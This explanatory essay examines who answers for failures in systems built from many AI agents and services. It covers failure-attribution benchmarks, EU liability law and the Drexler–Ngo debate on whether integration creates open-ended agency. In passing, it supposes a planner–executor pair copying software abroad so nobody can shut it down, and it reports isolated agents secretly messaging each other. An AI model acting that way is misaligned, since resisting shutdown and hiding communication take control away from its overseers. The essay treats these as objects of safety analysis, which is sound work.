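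In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) study products that a company assembles from other companies' services, which may depend on further services. Each company can see its own suppliers and customers but little beyond them. Cobbe and her colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. If the shop had rented its product pages from one company and its checkout from another, the worker in week 8 could not have found the ten-minute delay by reading the code. A supplier can also change its service for all its clients at once, so the combination the owner tested on Friday may have changed by Monday.

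*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that loose networks of developers with no clear hierarchy often build automated cars, which makes it difficult to determine in advance who is in command and should answer for the result.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can work out which agent in a team of AI agents caused a failure. (They are a different group from the designers of the spine-and-branches system.) Their definition of a decisive error resembles the usual test of a cause. A mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to match, would make the failed job succeed. If there are several, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

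Three experts reviewed 184 failures collected from 127 teams of agents and marked the agent and step responsible for each. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per case, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases they marked. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

GPT-4o then tried to match the experts' answers in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the record, keeping the half it thought contained the mistake. The table shows average results across automatically designed and hand-built teams, and across runs where GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the original job.

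| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole record helped the model identify the responsible agent, probably because it could compare the agents' behaviour, but the model then found the right step less often than guessing would. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better.

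These are old models, and methods have improved. Later in 2025, West, Weng and colleagues had a model reason explicitly about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently (*Abduct, Act, Predict*). They reported finding the right step in 47.5% of failures by automatically designed teams and 29.3% of failures by the hand-built team. That is a large gain, but the method still picks the wrong step more than half the time.

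The methods did better on groups of failures. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures over the whole set. This is useful to a developer deciding which component to improve, but it is little help to someone who has to answer for one particular failure, or to a customer who wants compensation for it.

The rule that the earliest error counts would be a problem even if judgments were more accurate. A judge who treated both changes to the shop as mistakes would have to blame the worker in week 4, whose change did no harm until someone else relied on it four weeks later. NASA used a similar rule for the orbiter, defining a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that better procedures, or better adherence to them, could have controlled. It classified the wrong unit as the only root cause, and the empty posts and missed warnings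 as contributing causes or observations. Such a rule lets investigators identify consistently where a chain of events began, but the person at the start of the chain isn't necessarily the one best able to stop it.

### European rules for integrators and component makers

The European Union addresses products made of many components in two laws. The AI Act gives companies duties and lets authorities fine those that neglect them, while the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation.

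Under the AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and ranking emergency patients. Article 25 determines when somebody else becomes the provider. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its emergency patients would therefore take on the provider's duties.

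The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended this article. The original company stops being the provider of the changed system, but it must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess the system's compliance, a description of its known limitations and ways it can fail, and access for testing. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that this gives companies further along the chain a clearer legal basis for requesting such help. The duty doesn't apply if the original company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier may be able to avoid the duty by including this restriction in its terms.

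A provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers what information and access they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, it also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws.

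The duty to describe limitations would have helped less with the orbiter's files than with the shop's pages, because nobody at Lockheed Martin knew that the unit was wrong. Even in the shop, a ten-minute-old stock count was not worth mentioning until the checkout began to use it. A supplier can describe only what it knows, and it may not know what its client plans to build.

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. If a defective component made the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's maker, who then settle their shares between themselves.

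Suppose an insulin pump contains software from another company, and an error in the software causes €90,000 of harm to a patient. She can recover all of it from the pump's manufacturer without finding out which company made the mistake. The software company can avoid liability if the defect came from the pump's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. So if the software and the pump both work as specified but are dangerous together, the manufacturer, which combined them, bears the cost.

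The directive also helps people who can't find out how a complicated product works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the customers who paid for missing coats would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

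### Strict liability, logs and a named owner

Liability without fault gives somebody a reason to check how the parts fit together. Suppose a joint test of the shop's pages and checkout costs $500, and without it there is a one-in-ten chance of losing $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so the test is worth buying. If only careless workers have to pay, nobody buys the test, because each did the assigned task properly and expects to pay nothing. If all ten workers share the loss equally, each expects to lose $200, which is less than the test costs, so no one would buy it alone. A single party who bears the whole loss gains $1,500 on average by buying the test.

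Spreading liability evenly over the components therefore repeats the original mistake. The argument is good, but it holds only if the party who pays knows what to test, which the shop's owner did not, and can afford the loss. A small company that combines powerful services could do far more damage than it could pay for, so it has too little reason to be careful unless it must carry insurance.

Logs preserve evidence after a session has ended. They also put pressure on a company that knows a court can draw conclusions if they are missing. But the experts who studied failed teams of agents had complete records and still needed nearly half an hour per case. Like the history of the shop's code, a log also doesn't show whose job it was to prevent the failure.

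The remaining remedy is to name one person who answers for the whole. The board found that people working on the orbiter's sister mission, the Mars Polar Lander, hesitated when asked who was in charge. It recommended appointing a mission manager and making sure everyone understood the role. Thompson recommends something similar for organisations in general. Because blame for past decisions is often spread too widely to assign, he would appoint overseers to monitor the organisation's structure and change it where necessary. They could then be held responsible for later failures caused by defects they should have corrected.

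The objection is that such a person may be only a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A company might find it easy to name a supervisor as responsible for the work of hundreds of agents and let that person take the blame. This would be unfair by Thompson's conditions, because a supervisor who could neither understand the work nor stop it would be acting in ignorance and under compulsion.

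Naming people can also make failures more likely. After the loss of the orbiter, the board saw that members of the lander's team had become defensive and were communicating less well as a result. But the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson argues that an analysis without individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next people who have to make such decisions.

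*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that a person can be responsible because an institution has assigned the responsibility fairly. For the assignment to be fair, a named owner of AI work would need the power to refuse a result, enough time to use that power, and the knowledge and independence that Thompson requires of overseers. Thompson notes that knowledge and independence conflict, since people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. Someone with an hour to compare 30 agents' results can't fairly be held responsible for a conflict between two of them, but can be held responsible for agreeing to those terms if refusing was a real choice. If it was not, responsibility passes up to whoever set the number of agents.

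The scapegoat objection is weaker against liability than against blame. A company can pay for harm without anyone calling one of its employees careless, so the law can make the company that combined the parts pay, while the named person answers only for checks they had the means to make. Employing someone with those means costs more than putting a name on a form. The shop would have to pay someone to read every change that touches the stock count and give them the authority to stop the worker in week 8.

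## Whether open-ended agency lies in the integrating function

The shop's owner could have an AI system read every change to the stock count instead of paying a person to do it. Suppose the same system also decides each Monday what the next worker should do, for as long as the shop exists. Each weekly worker would still have a bounded task, but the system would have the open-ended agency that the owner had used bounded tasks to avoid. Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether good integration has to involve open-ended agency.

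### Management as one more service

Drexler starts from the fact that people already work together to do things nobody could do alone. A company can build an aircraft because its members learn and do different things, and Adam Smith noticed the same advantage in making pins. Drexler adds that managing several tasks has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge central to them. The manager of a chemical plant has to know when the new reactor will be ready and what it will cost, but she can leave the chemistry to the chemists. On this view, the integrator is another specialist and doesn't have to know everything the workers know.

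Drexler argues that a single agent doing all the work would still have to manage it, because a complicated task has the same parts wherever it happens. A system for engineering design, for example, has to discuss with the client what to build, turn the answers into technical specifications, generate and score candidate designs, and keep the results in a library. An agent that had learned engineering would have to do all this too, but inside a "black box" where nobody could see the steps. He also describes a translation program from 2017 that its developers trained as a whole. One component learned to pass pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise although nobody had assigned them specialities.

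No part of the design system has the job of improving itself or steering the world towards some state. Other services improve it. Those services need improving too, but Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite", because development services can improve one another.

He also denies that such services add up to one agent. Economists call an agent rational if it acts as though it assigned every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Even if each service is rational, there is no standard way to combine their utilities, and several rational agents can reach a result that they all like less than another possible one. The owner can also make services compete, or have one criticise another's proposals. She can consult either of two rivals, which she could not do if they were a single agent.

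These points show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but some collections may be, and Drexler grants that people could combine services to reproduce the behaviour of any agent. His comparison with organisations partly works against him, because a company can pursue the same business for a century while every employee goes home at night and eventually retires. Dividing the work among people with limited jobs therefore doesn't stop an organisation from pursuing a goal indefinitely.

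Drexler revisited his position in 2023, after capable language models had arrived. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, because one model has very broad abilities. He still thought developers could easily adapt a general model to a narrow role. But he also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and work much like general agents that share people's aims. He thought these services would differ from such agents because they would be built from parts that people could direct, monitor and upgrade, and whose failures would be milder. Drexler thus concedes much of the claim that integration brings agency, but there is still a dispute about whether an integrator built from parts is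 safer than one built in a single piece.

### Ngo's two objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo objects that many complex tasks don't divide easily. While writing the comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it.

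With AI systems, unlike with people, a harness can copy the entire working text of the session that did the reading into the session that does the writing, so nothing has to pass through a summary. This preserves the understanding from the first session but gives up much of the split, because the boundary between the sessions no longer limits what information the second one has.

Ngo accepts that an advanced system might have modules. But he doubts the value of modules whose roles people have to specify, or even understand, because he expects systems that learn their own internal organisation to do better. He points out that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling the brain a set of services would not make it safer.

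Ngo accepts that many services can be bounded and short-sighted. His other objection is that an overseer allocating those services on a large scale would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and probably "arbitrarily long episodes" in which to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them. Ngo sees a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

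Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends parts of Drexler's position, replies that broad knowledge alone does not make the overseer an agent and points to Drexler's example of translation.

The long episodes matter more, but monitoring a long plan does not obviously require a long episode. Each Monday the owner could start a fresh overseer that reads the record, sets the week's task with the help of a terminal value, and ends. This would work only as well as the record and the terminal value could replace what a continuing overseer would remember and foresee. Ngo expects this kind of answer, and writes that the real disagreement would then be about how well the divided overseer could compete.

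### A planner joined to an executor

Suppose the owner has two services. A planner thinks for an hour about any goal she gives it and writes a plan. Each time the executor runs, it reads the plan, carries out the next step, marks it as done and ends. She asks for a plan to keep the shop in business for ten years, and step 14 is to copy the shop's software to servers abroad so that nobody can shut it down. The planner gains nothing from the shop's survival, and the executor only copies some files. Yet together they do what Bostrom expected of a persistent agent with a reason to go on existing, because limiting the planner to an hour and the executor to one step doesn't limit how far the plan reaches.

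Shah first thought that such a pair would not seek survival or resources in this way, but then withdrew the claim. He now said the danger lies in the plan rather than in either service. He expected this to make the danger easier to deal with, though he could not say exactly why. One likely reason is that a person, or a model that predicts what people would approve of, can check the plan before the executor starts. That check would not be possible if an agent kept its plan inside itself.

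A developer in a hurry could remove the check and have the planner write directly for the executor. Separating the two services creates a place for a check, but the safety comes from somebody carrying it out.

The pair also stops at the end of the plan. It continues only if something calls the planner again with the same goal and an update on what has happened since.

### Pressure to let the system act

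Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect developers to remove the person in the middle. A tool AI only answers questions, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable, only partly because they are slower. A system that learns to choose actions can also learn to choose which data to study, which calculations to run and when to look something up, so it becomes better at answering questions too.

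Searching for a fault shows the advantage of choosing actions one at a time. Suppose that the shop's software worked before its last 1,024 changes and fails now, and that a program can test the version after any change. An agent can test the middle version, discard the half of the changes that cannot contain the fault, and repeat, finding the faulty change in 10 tests. A service that had to list all its tests in advance would need 1,023 to be certain of finding it. A tool could suggest one test at a time, but if the owner took half an hour to approve each one, the search would take five hours longer.

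*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that a tool asked for the best plan might propose that its owner let it act as an agent, because the best plan uses all of the owner's resources, including the AI itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them, and that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents anyway.

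Companies have built many such agents since Gwern wrote, which supports the economic part of the argument. But the search for the fault ends after ten tests. Its advantage comes from choosing each action based on the last result, and an agent can do that within a bounded episode. Drexler's scheme allows agents of this kind.

The same economic reasons that favour letting an AI system choose its next test also favour letting it choose next week's task. This pressure is stronger on the integrator, because ongoing work always produces another result to respond to.

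### Dividing the overseer again

The owner could try to avoid a powerful overseer by splitting its work into services. Every Monday, one service reads the latest changes and lists possible conflicts, another proposes tasks, and a third compares the proposals with the budget. Each runs for at most an hour. A short program, about as simple as the one that adjusted the charge for test hours, runs them in order and sends the result to the week's worker. Because this program only follows a timetable, the regress of overseers stops almost at once.

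But a timetable doesn't show what the division leaves out. If no service is assigned to check whether two parts of the shop rely on the same number, the shop may oversell its coats again. The owner could add a service that reviews the routine monthly and changes it where necessary. That service might also miss something, and adding another to review it would only move the problem. The reviewing service could instead revise its own instructions along with the other services', which is the kind of loop Drexler had in mind.

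The owner has three ways to end the regress:

- She can leave the routine fixed, and accept that it will handle only what she foresaw.
- She can review the routine herself, in which case she remains the one who pursues the goal over an unlimited time.
- She can let the services revise their own division of labour. The whole then chooses and revises its subtasks without limit, although every service in it ends within the hour.

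So dividing the overseer means that no single service has to be an open-ended agent, but the third arrangement can still be one. How much this matters depends on how often the routine needs to change. The owner of a quiet shop could review hers once a year and lose little. In research, each finding can change which questions are worth asking and who should work on them, so a fixed routine would soon be out of date, and a person who kept reviewing it would have little time for anything else.

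### Plans that bind later sessions

Philosophers have long asked what makes a person's actions on different days the work of one agent. Michael Bratman, who set out his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), gives plans a central place in the answer. People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. Someone who decides to fly to Rome in May can choose a hotel later. The decision gives her a reason to work out the means, such as buying a ticket, and rules out conflicting options, such as a meeting in Oslo on the same day. It is also fairly stable, so she doesn't reopen it every morning, even if she might choose differently starting from scratch. In later work, Bratman argues that such plans, which refer back to earlier decisions and forward to later actions, help make a life the life of a single agent over time.

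A written record could serve some of the same function for the shop. Suppose the worker in week 3 writes down that the shop identifies customers by password, and later workers treat the matter as settled. The worker in week 6 might still prefer login links, but the recorded plan rules them out. Unlike a note that passwords exist, the entry limits what later workers may choose.

Whose plan this is depends on who may change it. If only the owner can reopen the decision, the workers are carrying out her plan, as employees do. If any session can reopen it for a good reason and commit its successors to a new one, the sessions together have much of the structure that Bratman finds in a planning agent, connected only by the file. Bratman was writing about people, who care whether their plans succeed. His theory identifies what a record would have to do to serve the function of intentions, but it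 doesn't settle whether a series of sessions has them.

### Three reviewers and one release

A group of people can also seem to act as one agent, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied what this requires. Suppose the shop may release a change only if the new feature works and customers' data stay private. Three reviewers judge the change.

| Reviewer | Does the feature work? | Do data stay private? | Release? |
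|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the release that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. It does not arise when there is only one judge. According to *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018), Pettit restated the problem so that it applies to any group, such as a political assembly or a committee of experts, and called it the discursive dilemma.

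List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a theorem they had proved two years earlier. Roughly, it concerns procedures that accept any consistent opinions the members may hold, give every member equal weight, and decide every question by the same rule. When the questions depend on one another as they do here, no such procedure always produces consistent collective judgments.

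The group therefore has to either vote on the two conditions and let the result decide the release, or vote only on the release and take no collective view of the conditions. A few lines of code could carry out either procedure, so the reviewers don't need a chairperson with opinions of her own, let alone a persistent agent.

Someone still has to choose the procedure, and the choice affects what the shop releases. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

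| State of the change | Chance of release if they vote on the conditions | Chance of release if they vote on the release |
|---|---|---|
| It meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| It meets only one | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the conditions lets more good changes through, and voting on the release stops slightly more bad ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a bad release does, which the vote-counting program can't determine.

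Consistency is harder to keep over time. A panel might approve both changes that led to the overselling, four weeks apart, even though it has always held that the shop must never sell more coats than it has. To stay consistent, the panel has to let its earlier decisions limit its later votes. Pettit argues that a group which does this may hold judgments that differ from what most of its members think, and can count as an agent in its own right. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group agent needs an organisational structure for forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks.

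On this account, the integrating function helps turn a group into an agent. But the function may be just a rule, so finding agency there doesn't imply a powerful mind. A group agent also doesn't have to be open-ended, since a panel may meet to judge one release and then disband.

### A record and a loop

Another view is that the agency lies in a durable record together with whatever starts the next session. The workers can be as short-lived as the owner likes because the goal persists in the record. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory. They argued that when Otto looks up a museum's address and walks there, the notebook is part of his mind.

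This view gets some support from what happens when parts are replaced or removed. If the owner switches to a different AI model, the new sessions read the file and continue the pursuit, whereas if she keeps the model and erases the file, the pursuit ends. However, a file and a timer achieve nothing by themselves, just as a calendar with a to-do list is not an agent. So the record and the loop may explain why the pursuit persists, while the agency belongs to the whole arrangement, including the sessions that do the thinking.

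What the record contains matters as well. The arrangements below could use the same model for sessions of the same length.

| What starts the next session | What the record holds | Who chooses the next task | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Notes on the code | The owner | Bounded services, with the owner pursuing the goal |
| A timer | Notes and a fixed list of tasks | The owner, in advance | A routine that ends with the list |
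| A timer | Notes and the goal "keep the shop in business" | Each session, for its successor | A persistent agent made of short sessions |

Someone watching a single session might not be able to tell the last two apart. Training that makes each session short-sighted wouldn't necessarily prevent the last one either. MONA removes the reward for influencing later steps, but a session that has learned to follow instructions may work towards a standing goal because it finds the goal in the record. A log of past events carries less risk of this, as long as the sessions treat it as history and take their instructions from the owner.

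The view has a practical advantage for the owner, who can read, edit and delete a file but could not do the same with a goal that training had built into a model. But she has to control every channel between sessions. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had been exchanging messages with each other. If sessions can leave notes in places the owner doesn't know about, deleting the official record may not end the pursuit of the goal.

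### Coordination trained into the lead model

Some developers now train one model to do both the work and the coordination. Apodex (2026) describes a model that learned from records of teams breaking down an objective, delegating parts of it, taking in results as they arrived and changing the plan. When the system runs, a lead agent can tell other agents about a finding, stop work that has become pointless and start new work. A program called AgentOS keeps the files, evidence and results in one lasting record of the task.

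The company reports that its full team system did best in the comparisons it published on a finance benchmark and a science benchmark. The team also used more computation than a single agent, so these results don't show how much of its advantage came from training the model to coordinate.

Apodex's design supports Ngo's expectation that developers would let systems learn how to organise their work instead of specifying every role. It fits poorly with Drexler's picture of management as a separate speciality, because the same model learns both to manage and to do the tasks. But the design keeps Drexler's bounds. Each job has what the company calls a task contract, with a fixed objective, required deliverables, limits on resources such as time and tokens, and a check at the end. If a user changes the objective substantially, a new contract begins, even if the files carry over.

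The lead model therefore chooses and revises its own subtasks, but only within one contract. For an ongoing objective, such as keeping a shop working, the open-ended part is writing each new contract, which the user does today. A developer could hand this job to the lead model by adding a timer and a standing goal to the program that runs it.
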